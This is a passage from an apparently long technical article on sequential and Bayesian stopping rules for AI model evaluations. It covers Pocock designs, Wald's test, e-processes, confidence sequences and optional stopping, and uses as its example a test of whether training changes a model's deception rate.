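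If the developer uses the lower threshold but ignores the futility rule, runs that should have stopped can still produce false positives, and the false-positive rate rises to 3.2%. With a non-binding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, and the developer may continue after a poor interim result without raising the risk of a false positive. Stata's *GSD intro* notes that a non-binding rule needs a slightly larger sample for the same power. Non-binding rules are safer for most evaluations, because an experimenter who sees a nearly promising result will be tempted to continue.

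Jennison's figures also suggest that a few looks give most of the possible saving. For one-sided tests with 90% power and binding futility rules, the best two-look design uses 73% of the fixed sample size, averaged over the case with no effect and the case with the planned effect. The best five-look design uses 59%, and the best 20-look design uses 52%.

A futility stop means only that the experiment was unlikely to find an effect. It doesn't show, for example, that faster training has left deception unchanged. Showing that still requires an equivalence or non-inferiority test, with its own error rate divided across the planned checks.

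### Estimating the effect after an early stop

A group sequential test controls how often the experimenter reports a false effect, but it doesn't correct the size of the reported effect. In the Pocock design for deception, the test stops at the first look only if the observed drop is at least 7.6 points. When the true drop is 5 points, the observed drop averages 9.3 points in tests that stop there.

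Suppose the experiment stops at the second look with an observed drop of 5.8 points. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 10.1. DeMets and Lan describe a correction that ranks possible results by strength of evidence and counts an earlier crossing of the stopping boundary as stronger than a later one. The lower limit is the smallest true effect that would give a result at least this strong 2.5% of the time. The corrected interval runs from about 0.8 to 10.0. The method does not change an interval from the first look, even though estimates from that look are the most exaggerated. This is because it guarantees coverage over all experiments, not separately for those that stop at a given look.

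*Repeated confidence intervals* are simpler and wider. They replace 1.96 with the threshold for the current look, which here gives 5.8 points ± 2.41 standard errors, or 0.4 to 11.1 points. They account for all the planned looks at once, so the experimenter can report one at every look, whether or not the experiment stops.

When outputs are cheap, the developer can also act on the early result and pay for a new run of fixed size to measure the effect. The estimate from the new run alone has no bias from early stopping.

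### What the evaluation must satisfy

The thresholds are valid only if each batch is a fair sample of the same population. For early stopping, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) requires that the order of observations within each group carries no information and that questions come in random order. Pilditch's stopping tool works with Inspect, an evaluation framework that can shuffle questions but doesn't by default. Many benchmark files list questions by topic or difficulty, so without shuffling, the first check could cover only the easiest topic.

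When questions come in groups, the experimenter should shuffle the groups rather than the individual questions. If a deception test rewords 20 scenarios into 400 questions, all the questions from one scenario should go in the same batch. Otherwise batches that share scenarios also share chance errors, and the formula for the correlation between looks no longer holds. For the same reason, each new batch should contain new questions with all their repeated draws, rather than a second draw on the old questions.

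The model, system prompt and grader must also stay the same throughout. If the provider updates the model between the second and third looks, the combined data describe neither version. The experimenter should record the exact model version with every output and start again if it changes.

Testing before a batch is complete can also bias the comparison. Answers that need long reasoning arrive late, and agents that get stuck may run until they time out. If the experimenter tests the first 293 results to arrive, quick answers will be over-represented, which may affect the two models differently. Waiting for whole batches takes time, but launching every batch at once to avoid the wait gives up the savings from stopping early.

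The plan also needs a rule for failed requests and refusals. It might allow up to two retries after a server error, count refusals as not deceptive but report them separately, and treat both models the same way. Without such a rule, an experimenter who sees an interim p-value of 0.02 can reach the 0.0158 threshold by reclassifying a few refusals.

### An application to vision-language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock-type testing to stored results from a leaderboard of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The leaderboard covers 206 models and 31 benchmarks. The experiments used six of the benchmarks, with about 14,400 examples. Testing began after 600 examples and was repeated after every 100 more.

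The framework offers six reasons to stop:

- The difference between two models is statistically significant.
- The difference falls within a preset equivalence margin.
- The confidence interval is narrow enough.
- A score is confidently above or below a target.
- A meaningful difference has become unlikely.
- More data would add little precision.

The main result is that a run needs 80% fewer examples when the user accepts an interval of 2.5 points on either side of a model's score. An interval of 2 points on either side took about 30% of the examples, and 1.5 points took about half. Most of this reduction comes from accepting a wider interval rather than from checking interim results. The width depends mainly on the number of examples, so an experimenter could have chosen about 2,900 examples in advance and expected similar precision. Sequential stopping helps mainly when the variance is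 hard to predict.

The other rules depend more on the results. Dropping models once they were confidently below 60 points reduced the share of examples used from 50% to 30%. When two models differed by more than 2 points, testing usually used at most 40% of the examples, but when they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole dataset. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, that models with similar scores may need almost the full benchmark.

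Arviv and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The fixed sample separated 55% of 1,000 pairs of models, and the sequential method separated 76%. The comparison favours the sequential method because it could use up to twelve times as many examples on a hard pair. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the fixed test is more powerful for a given number of examples.

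### Can the user stop for any reason?

Arviv and colleagues remark that the method's guarantees hold whatever the user's reason for stopping. This is mostly true at a planned look. The 5% false-positive limit covers all the scheduled looks together, so an experimenter who runs out of money and stops at the third of five looks hasn't raised the false-positive rate, and the repeated confidence interval is still valid. But the experimenter can't claim a significant effect unless the statistic has crossed its threshold, and stopping early loses some of the planned power.

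The remark doesn't hold for unplanned looks. Arviv and colleagues list a preset number of looks as one of the method's assumptions. Checking after every 100 examples from 600 to 14,400 would mean 139 looks. An experimenter who sets Pocock thresholds for five looks and then extends the experiment to ten raises the false-positive rate to about 7%. As the number of looks grows without limit, the rate approaches 100%.

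The equivalence rule also has to require that the whole interval lie within the margin, as in any equivalence test. An observed difference within the margin is not enough, because with 293 questions per model, a true 5-point drop in deception would appear as a difference of less than 2 points about 16% of the time.

The guarantee for one comparison also does not extend to a ranking. Arviv and colleagues compare models in pairs and omit the correction for multiple comparisons to keep the study simple. Five equally good models make ten pairs. Even if each pair's test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false difference is about 29% when the models' errors are independent. A Bonferroni correction gives each pair an overall alpha of 0.5%, which the experimenter uses to calculate the threshold for each look at that pair.

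## Can a test stay valid whenever it is stopped?

The thresholds of a group sequential test are valid only for the planned looks. Other tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% even if the experimenter checks after every answer and stops at any point, for any reason, but they need a larger maximum sample or give wider intervals.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Suppose the developer knows from a very large earlier evaluation that the old model deceives on 20% of questions, and wants to know whether the new model's rate is still 20% or has fallen to 15%. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test* for choosing between two exact values like these. Factories first used the test for quality control.

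After each answer, the experimenter updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the answers so far if the rate is 15%, divided by their probability if it is 20%. A deceptive answer multiplies the ratio by 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. An honest one multiplies it by 0.85/0.80, or 1.0625. The natural logarithms of these factors are −0.288 and +0.061, so one deceptive answer cancels nearly five honest ones.

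With an alpha of 5% and a 20% chance of missing a real drop (80% power), the test has two boundaries:

- At 0.80/0.05 = 16, or +2.77 on the logarithmic scale, the experimenter stops and reports a drop.
- At 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, or −1.56 on the logarithmic scale, the experimenter stops and reports no drop.

The upper boundary is set at 16 to limit false reports of a drop to 5%. Any series of answers that ends there is at least 16 times as likely at a rate of 15% as at 20%, so if 80% of experiments end there when the rate is 15%, at most 80%/16, or 5%, can end there when it is 20%. After 200 answers, the experimenter would report a drop if 26 or fewer were deceptive and no drop if 40 or more were.

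The average sample size is roughly the average final total divided by the average step. If the true rate is 15%, the final total averages 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91 and the step averages 0.0084, which gives about 228 answers. If the rate is still 20%, the same calculation gives about 148. The true averages are slightly larger because the total usually overshoots the boundary. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs 367 answers for the same alpha and power. This is far below the earlier 903 per model because the old model's rate is already known and only a drop counts. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two rates.

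The proof doesn't cover rates in between. At a true rate of 17.4%, the average step is zero, so the total moves up and down at random until it happens to reach a boundary. An experiment then needs about 250 answers on average, but more than one in five needs over 367, and one or two in a hundred need over 1,000. About 36% of these experiments would report a drop. The developer could set a maximum sample, but would then need to recalculate the error rates.

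### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The likelihood ratio can also be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new model deceives less. Each deceptive answer multiplies the wealth by 0.75 and each honest one by 1.0625. If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1.0625 = 1, so the bets are fair. Getting rich from fair bets is unlikely, so a large fortune is evidence that the rate isn't 20%.

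An *e-process* generalises this wealth to any running quantity that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen using only the results so far. The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-process in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), which also constructs more flexible ones.

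*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck. For an alpha of 5%, the proof takes five steps:

1. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected return. The expected wealth after any fixed number of answers, n, is therefore at most $1.
2. Suppose the gambler stops betting on reaching $20. Betting nothing is also a fair bet, so the expected wealth after n answers is still at most $1.
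3. Let q be the probability of reaching $20 within n answers. The gambler then holds at least $20, and otherwise holds at least $0, since the bets never lead to debt. The expected wealth is therefore at least 20q dollars.
4. It follows that 20q ≤ 1, so q is at most 5%.
5. The limit is the same for every n, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is also at most 5%.

For any alpha, with W_t as the wealth after t answers, the general result is

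P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

An experimenter who reports an effect only once the wealth has reached 1/α can therefore stop whenever they like. If there is no real effect, the wealth ever reaches 1/α in at most a share α of experiments. This limits false reports whatever the reason for stopping, even if the experimenter could see future answers when deciding to stop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* for a program that compares several candidates at once, where one comparison may stop because of results in another.

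### A worked example

Suppose the old and new models answer the same questions. Under the null hypothesis, when only one of them deceives on a question, it is equally likely to be either model. The gambler bets half the current wealth, at even odds, that it is the old model. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Questions on which the models agree leave it unchanged.

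Suppose the model that deceives in each of the first thirteen disagreements is old, old, new, old, old, old, new, and then old six times. The gambler's wealth after each disagreement is $1.50, $2.25, $1.13, $1.69, $2.53, $3.80, $1.90, $2.85, $4.27, $6.41, $9.61, $14.40, and $21.60. It passes $20 at the thirteenth disagreement, when the count is 11 to 2, and the experimenter can report that the new model deceives less. A one-sided test planned for exactly thirteen disagreements would have been significant at 10 to 3, when the gambler would have had only $7.21.

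The size of the bet affects how fast the wealth grows but not the false-positive rate. In the mild pool from earlier sections, 61% of disagreements favour the new model. A gambler who stakes half their wealth on each one would go broke in the long run, because recovering from one loss takes more than one win. The best stake is about 22% in that pool and about 45% in the sharp pool. The experimenter doesn't know the best stake in advance, so *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) averages the wealth of five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, and the gambler with the best-chosen stake soon contributes most of it.

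### The price in power

Suppose the developer runs the test of 20% against 15% as an e-process, with a threshold of 20 and no lower boundary. With a maximum of 367 answers, its power is about 65%, compared with 80% for the fixed test. To reach 80% power, the maximum must rise to about 520 answers, or 1.4 times the fixed size, whereas Pocock's design with five planned looks needs 1.23 times. With a maximum of about 520, the e-process stops after about 300 answers on average if the true rate is 15%, but almost always uses the full 520 if the rate is still 20%.

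Wald's test needs far fewer samples when nothing has changed because it stops at the lower boundary. The developer can also abandon an e-process early without raising the false-positive rate, but abandoning tests of real improvements reduces power. A test that allows unlimited looks seems worth using mainly when nobody can predict when the looks will come or how large the sample might get. It isn't obviously the better choice for a script that can test at five fixed points.

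### From tests to confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long sampling goes on. To build one, the experimenter runs a separate e-process against each possible value of the deception rate and keeps the values whose e-process has never reached 20. An interval can miss the true rate only if the e-process against that rate has reached 20, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that ever happening is at most 5%.

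The calculation is simple for yes-or-no answers. Take a candidate rate v and a gambler who believes the rate is θ. After k deceptive answers out of n, this gambler has

(θ/v)^k × ((1 − θ)/(1 − v))^(n−k)

The average wealth of gamblers with every belief θ from 0 to 1 is 1 / [(n + 1) × P_v(k)], where P_v(k) is the probability of exactly k deceptive answers out of n if the rate is v. The experimenter therefore rules out v once P_v(k) falls to 0.05/(n + 1) or below.

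The table compares the resulting intervals with ordinary 95% intervals when 20% of answers are deceptive. For simplicity, it uses only the count at each sample size and ignores values already ruled out.

| Answers | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 9.3% to 34.8% | 1.6 |
| 400 | 16.1% to 23.9% | 13.7% to 27.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,600 | 18.0% to 22.0% | 16.5% to 23.8% | 1.9 |
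| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 18.5% to 21.6% | 2.0 |

The confidence sequence needs about 1,400 answers to become as narrow as the ordinary interval at 400. A different average over the gamblers can reduce the ratio of the two widths to about 1.55 near one chosen sample size, but it makes the intervals wider elsewhere. Because of the law of the iterated logarithm, no average keeps this ratio fixed forever.

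The extra width lets the developer use the interval for any decision at any time. The developer can stop when it is narrow enough, when it lies wholly below a limit, or when an interval for the difference between two models lies within an equivalence margin. Low wealth alone would not justify concluding that the models are equivalent, since it may only mean that there are too few data. The observed rate when the test stops can still be biased, as with any data-dependent stop, so the interval is safer to report.

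### Choosing which questions to ask

If older models have answered a benchmark, an evaluator can use their records to see which questions are hard, and might save effort by asking the most informative ones first. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tested this idea in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using simulated models and 500 questions. Their software predicted the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, chose the next question, and stopped when the confidence sequence was 5 to 15 points wide. They compared choosing questions uniformly at random with a rule that maximised the expected growth of the gamblers' wealth and with two mixed strategies.

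No rule was best everywhere, and uniform choice was often competitive and sometimes better. In one experiment, one of the two betting methods did much worse with the growth rule than with uniform choice, even though the software was given the true probability for every question. This happens because keeping the estimate unbiased requires giving more weight to answers to rarely chosen questions. One such answer could then bankrupt the gambler, so all the stakes have to shrink. For a gambler who bets that accuracy is above 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the paper's formula gives a largest safe stake of 0.56 under uniform choice, but 0.09 if some question has only a tenth of the uniform chance of being chosen. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, likewise notes that uneven sampling can reduce an estimate's variance and still widen its confidence sequence.

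Hsu and Shekhar show the savings as curves for each type of simulated model and give no overall percentage. Some curves reach 500, which means the method never achieved the target width. Each average in the main comparison comes from only 16 runs. The software also tests a finite grid of possible accuracies, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say is not valid in general. The experiments are a good reason to try uniform choice first, but they don't show how much a good adaptive rule could save on real models.

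*CELEUS* (2026) makes the adaptive approach work better on three large collections of questions. A small model supplies a guess of whether the larger model's answer to each question is wrong. The method tends to check the questions where this guess is likely to be off, and it weights the corrections so that the estimate stays unbiased. The table gives the median number of checked answers needed for a 95% interval 5 points wide:

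| Collection | Standard e-process | *CELEUS* without guesses, uniform choice | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54% to 62%, but the version with uniform choice and no guesses already achieves between 62% and 82% of that saving, which fits what Hsu and Shekhar found. All three methods also need far more labels than a fixed sample. With 1,537 randomly chosen questions, an ordinary 95% interval is at most 5 points wide whatever the accuracy, so even the full method uses at least two to four times as many. A fixed sample size is usually the better choice for an evaluator who wants only a given precision.

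Also, *CELEUS* reduces the number of labels needed, not the number of model calls, because it needs the model's answers to the whole collection before it starts. This suits a deception test in which people grade the answers and generating them takes little compute. It wouldn't help with agent runs that take a lot of compute.

The paper also shows why adaptive methods need this kind of test. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same results to group the questions and to calculate its intervals. In simulations, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. The *CELEUS* rate is so far below 5% that it suggests the intervals are wider than necessary.

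Human auditors often choose each test case by judgment after seeing the last result. Zhou and colleagues point out that no test can then support a conclusion about average performance, because the auditor is looking for the worst cases. An e-process can still test the claim that the model meets a standard on every sizeable group of inputs, and in their experiments this test sometimes gave a conclusive result after only 20 observations.

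### Leaderboards and self-improving programs

People read leaderboards while results are still arriving, so repeated looks are a problem for ranks too. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results. Ordinary 95% rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of simulations, depending on the test used to construct them. With a single planned look, they were wrong in under 4% of simulations.

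Their remedy starts with a list of every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each pair of models, two imaginary gamblers bet on opposite sides. Gamblers who bet against a true ordering should stay poor, so the method eliminates an ordering once the average wealth of those betting against it reaches 20. It reports only what is true in every remaining ordering, and in the same simulation it erred 1.6% of the time. Three models have 13 possible orderings but eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need shortcuts, some of which confirm fewer differences.

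The method can stop testing a model once it has answered the question about that model. Using stored results for 395 models on MMLU, it identified the top three with 6.2% of the full evaluation. That figure is low mostly because few of the models were close to the top three. Identifying the top three among only the twenty best models took 31% of the full evaluation. Closely ranked models were also hard to separate. Halfway through each benchmark, the method had confirmed 50% of the true differences among the top twenty on MMLU and none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

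At a single planned look halfway through, the method did at least as well as the strongest fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks. At earlier planned looks, the fixed-sample methods confirmed more. The halfway result is good partly because the benchmark is finite. When the evaluator asks the questions in random order without repeats, the remaining questions can change the final score less and less, and no uncertainty about that score remains after the last one. This applies only to the score on that benchmark, so predicting performance on new questions needs an extra margin.

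Sequential tests can also be used to decide which changes a self-improving program keeps. In the system that Wang and colleagues study, the program proposes several edited versions of itself in each round and compares them with its current version on a fixed set of tasks. Their method tests every version on the tasks in the same random order, so the current version has to be scored only once on each task. It also uses earlier rounds to predict scores, then bets on the differences between the actual and predicted scores. In six recorded experiments in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, this method decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. An exact version, which stops only when no possible values of the unread scores could change the decision, needed 39.9%. Bad predictions make the betting method slower but don't add errors, provided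 that the predictions are set before the random order is drawn.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Ville's inequality applies to one gambler who keeps the same fortune throughout. An agent that abandons a disappointing run and restarts with a new dollar has up to a 5% chance of a false positive each time, and up to a 64% chance of at least one over 20 independent runs. One remedy is to multiply the threshold by the number of runs, which raises it from 20 to 400 for 20 runs. Wealth grows roughly exponentially when the effect is real, so reaching 400 takes only about twice as much data as reaching 20. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, similarly find that the penalty for publishing the best of V private versions of a model grows only like log V. They cite a developer who tested 27 versions for a public leaderboard. The correction requires an honest count of attempts,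 which the published result doesn't contain.

The same problem arises when a program runs many rounds. Limiting the error rate to 5% in each round doesn't limit it to 5% across the whole series, so Wang and colleagues require the limits for all the rounds to add up to 5%. One way is to allow 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and so on, so each round needs stronger evidence than the last.

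A gambler must also place each bet before seeing the outcome. An experimenter who sees a disappointing result, narrows the definition of "deceptive" and regrades all the old answers breaks this rule, because they chose the definition after seeing which answers it would remove. With ten definitions to choose from, the false-positive rate could be as high as 50%. Applying the new definition only to future answers is legitimate, but a significant result then shows only that the models differ under at least one of the two definitions.

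Dependent answers can cause even more false positives here than in an ordinary test, because each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth. In the worked example, suppose the test has ten rewordings of each scenario and each model gives the same answer to all ten. A scenario on which the models disagree now multiplies the wealth by 1.5¹⁰, or 58, if the gambler wins, and by about 0.001 if the gambler loses. The average multiplier is 29 instead of 1, and the first such scenario gives a false positive half the time. The experimenter can avoid this by placing one bet per scenario, on the difference between the models' average scores.

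If a model changes during sampling, the false-positive limit may still hold, but the meaning of the result changes. Suppose the new model deceives less than the old one for 300 questions, and then an update by the provider removes the difference. The wealth from the first 300 questions may already have passed 20. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the new model never had an advantage would then be correct, but it would not be evidence that the current version is better. Khosravi and Huo therefore separate the claim that one model had an advantage at some point from the claim that it has led on average so far, and use a different wealth formula for the second. A confidence sequence for a single deception rate has a worse problem, because after the update there is no single rate for it to contain.

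An e-process also assumes that the records are genuine. With the stakes in the worked example, eight forged wins in a row would raise the wealth from $1 to $25.60. Khosravi and Huo propose publishing the number of corrupted records that each claim could withstand. A claim with a wealth of $1 million, which is 50,000 times the threshold of 20, would withstand 26 forged wins, because each can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5. Changing a loss into a win triples the wealth, so the claim would withstand only nine such changes. On 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, clear differences between models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the method tested all pairs at once, it could not confirm that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

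## Does the stopping rule matter in a Bayesian analysis?

Group sequential tests and e-processes correct for repeated looks at the data with stricter thresholds or wider intervals. Many Bayesian statisticians think no correction is needed, because the rule that ended the sampling doesn't change the evidence in the data.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, probabilities that express what the experimenter believes before seeing the data. The experimenter then uses the data to update the prior to a *posterior*. To compare two hypotheses, the experimenter multiplies their prior odds by the *Bayes factor* to get the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

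### Two designs with the same data

Suppose the old and new models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them deceives on 12 questions. It is the old model on nine and the new model on three. Let θ be the probability that it is the old one, so the null hypothesis is θ = 0.5. The experimenter might have reached this result in two ways:

- By planning to stop after 12 disagreements. The one-sided p-value is the probability of nine or more out of 12, which is 0.073.
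- By planning to stop at the third disagreement in which the new model deceives. The p-value is the probability that this takes at least 12 disagreements, which is 0.033.

The result is significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not under the first. Berger and Wolpert (1988) use the same counts for a coin in *The Likelihood Principle* (they print the second p-value as 0.0338, a small slip). The probability of the data is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. These differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when the experimenter compares values of θ. If the experimenter considers every θ from 0.5 to 1 equally likely given that the training worked, the Bayes factor in favour of an improvement is 2.7 under both plans.

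The same cancellation happens with any rule that depends only on the data so far. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains that a stopping rule can make some datasets especially likely, but does so equally under both hypotheses.

### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood function* is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown value. According to the *likelihood principle*, it contains all the information that an experiment provides about that value, so two experiments with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived this from two principles that most statisticians accept. Applied to the example, the argument goes like this:

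1. Suppose a coin flip chooses between the two designs. Only the design actually used should matter for the conclusion.
2. Suppose the result is nine to three. Whatever θ is, there is an 80% chance that the coin chose the first design, because 220 is 80% of 275. Learning how the coin landed therefore says nothing more about θ.
3. So the evidence about θ must be the same in both designs.

Berger and Wolpert think both premises are very hard to reject, though they report that Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting the conclusion.

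They also retell a story about how much p-values depend on intentions. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations with a test statistic of 2.0, which is just significant. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist says "collect another 100", so the threshold rises to 2.18 and the result is no longer significant. The scientist collects another 100 and reaches 2.2, but would have gone on to a third batch if a grant had been renewed, so significance now depends on the grant committee's decision. *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who drew the practical conclusion in 1963 that it is "entirely appropriate" to collect data until the point is proven or disproven, or until time, money or patience runs out.

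In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a debate among statisticians, Peter Armitage agrees that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he counts this against Bayesian methods. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) similarly argues that a p-value should reflect the chance of reaching significance at any of the looks at the data, because otherwise it misstates how well the data support the conclusion.

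Berger and Wolpert apply the principle only to data already in hand, which narrows the disagreement. They say that choosing between designs obviously involves stopping rules. A developer who is writing a plan has no data yet, and needs to know how often the plan would lead them to approve useless training.

The principle also requires that the decision to stop carry no information about θ beyond what is in the data. Suppose an agent's evaluation ends after an hour, and deceptive answers take longer to write. The number of answers collected in that hour is then evidence about the deception rate. Berger and Wolpert handle such cases by recording the times and analysing them as part of the data.

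### Rouder's simulations

Rouder tested whether posterior odds remain accurate under optional stopping. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. If the odds are accurate, then among experiments with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, about 3.5 times as many should come from the no-effect group as from the other. The counts were 3,072 and 858, a ratio of 3.6.

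He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. This changed the distribution of the odds a lot, creating clumps at the two stopping points, but the odds still matched the true ratios. They also matched when sampling stopped at p < 0.05. That rule raised the significance test's false-positive rate to 11.5%, but most of the false positives had odds of only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of an effect. This match between stated and actual odds is called *calibration*, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that it holds in a wide range of cases.

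The calibration depends on which experiments it averages over. In Rouder's simulations, half the experiments have no effect, as the prior odds assume, and the other half have true effects drawn from the analyst's own prior. That prior fixed the effect size at 0.4 in the first simulations and was a bell curve centered on zero in later ones.

Suppose that only 10 of a developer's 100 training changes work, but the developer starts each test at even odds that the change works and stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 in favor. The data have then multiplied the odds by 10. Since the true prior odds are 1 to 9, the true posterior odds are only 10 to 9, even if the prior for the size of the effect is right. Nearly half of the changes that pass would be useless.

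### When the prior is a convenience

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that few analysts believe their priors in the sense Rouder's result requires. Most use a default prior chosen for mathematical convenience. One popular test assumes that effects follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. For maize that normally grows 2 metres tall, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, this prior gives a new fertiliser more than a one in 20 chance of adding at least 6 metres.

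De Heide and Grünwald therefore repeated the simulation with one fixed, realistic effect instead of drawing effects from the prior. The stated odds were somewhat wrong when each experiment had ten observations. They were much worse when experiments stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, and the odds from experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence.

For example, suppose the experimenter's prior makes every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely if the models differ, and sampling stops once the Bayes factor passes 3. Sampling can stop after four disagreements at the earliest, if the same model deceives in all of them. This has a probability of 40% under the prior and 12.5% under the null hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 3.2. But if the true θ is 0.61, as in the mild pool, the probability is only 16%, and the Bayes factor should have been 1.3. It is too high because the prior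 gives a lot of weight to huge differences between the models, which would make an early streak likely.

Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. *Jeffreys priors*, which are calculated from the design using a formula, differ between the two designs. With nine agreements and three disagreements, the posterior average of θ is 0.73 for the fixed design and 0.76 for the other, so an analyst who uses these priors violates the likelihood principle. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use the Jeffreys prior for a coin whether they would accept a bet that the prior makes favourable, and most said no.

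Rouder's result is correct, but this criticism seems right for most evaluations, since an experimenter will probably use the software's default prior. A developer with records of many earlier training changes could build a better prior from them.

Rouder discusses a harder case, in which neither hypothesis is true. In the earlier test of a 20% deception rate against 15%, a true rate of 17.4% favours neither hypothesis on average, so an experimenter with no maximum sample will eventually reach 10 to 1, or any other odds, in favour of a drop. Rouder answers that odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information, whatever the stopping rule. That is true, but the experimenter may not know the models are wrong.

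### An interval that always excludes zero

A *flat* prior treats every possible value as equally plausible. With this prior and large samples, the 95% posterior interval for the difference between two models' scores is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an experimenter who keeps sampling until this interval excludes zero will eventually succeed, even if the models are equally deceptive. A Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule then reports a 95% probability that the difference lies in the interval, even though the rule guaranteed that the interval would exclude the true difference of zero.

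Berger and Wolpert accept this. They argue that values near the observed difference really are more plausible than zero, unless there was already a reason to single out zero. In that case, the prior should give zero its own probability. Suppose the experimenter gives a probability of 50% to no difference, and spreads the other 50% in a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the interval first excludes zero at 10,000 questions per model, the posterior probability of no difference is about 57%. If it takes a million questions per model, the probability is about 93%. A barely significant result favours the null hypothesis more strongly when it took more questions to reach.

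Training changes often do nothing, or close to it, so a flat prior is a poor choice for an evaluation that might stop early.

### A bound that both sides accept

When the null hypothesis is a single exact value, a Bayes factor against it is an e-process. The prior on θ works like the crowd of gamblers in the previous section, each betting on a different value, and the Bayes factor is their average wealth. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the experimenter checks the data. This holds for any proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), even an unrealistic one, as long as the experimenter fixes it in advance.

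| Bayes factor required | Maximum chance of reaching it with no effect | Maximum chance in at least one of 20 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | over 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |

An experimenter who stops at a Bayes factor of 10 could therefore have up to twice the usual false-positive rate. The bound applies to the Bayes factor, not to the posterior odds, which also depend on the prior odds. An experimenter who starts with prior odds of 5 to 1 in favour of an effect needs a Bayes factor of only 2 to reach posterior odds of 10 to 1.

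The bound usually fails when the null hypothesis covers many values. For example, if each model answers its own set of questions, the null hypothesis is that both deceive at the same rate, but it doesn't specify that rate. The Bayes factor then averages over possible rates, and the bound need not hold at the true rate. De Heide and Grünwald show that the Bayesian t-test is an exception, but warn against assuming that the same is true for tables of yes-or-no results. Giving both models the same questions and analysing only the disagreements avoids the problem, because the null hypothesis is then exactly θ = 0.5.

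### What a Bayesian plan still has to fix

The experimenter has to choose the prior before seeing the data. With nine disagreements against three, an experimenter who picks θ = 0.75 afterwards because it fits best gets a Bayes factor of 4.8 instead of 2.7. If the experimenter updates this choice after every answer, the Bayes factor will eventually pass any threshold, for the same reason that a p-value eventually falls below 0.05.

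The plan also needs a threshold, and a maximum sample size in case the Bayes factor never reaches it. Rouder himself suggests that researchers state the stopping protocol before collecting data. They can choose the threshold by simulating the error rates. De Heide and Grünwald describe a study that did this for the Bayesian t-test. With at least 20 observations and stopping when the Bayes factor reached 7 to 1 in either direction, the test missed fewer than 4% of effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and needed considerably fewer observations on average than an ordinary t-test.

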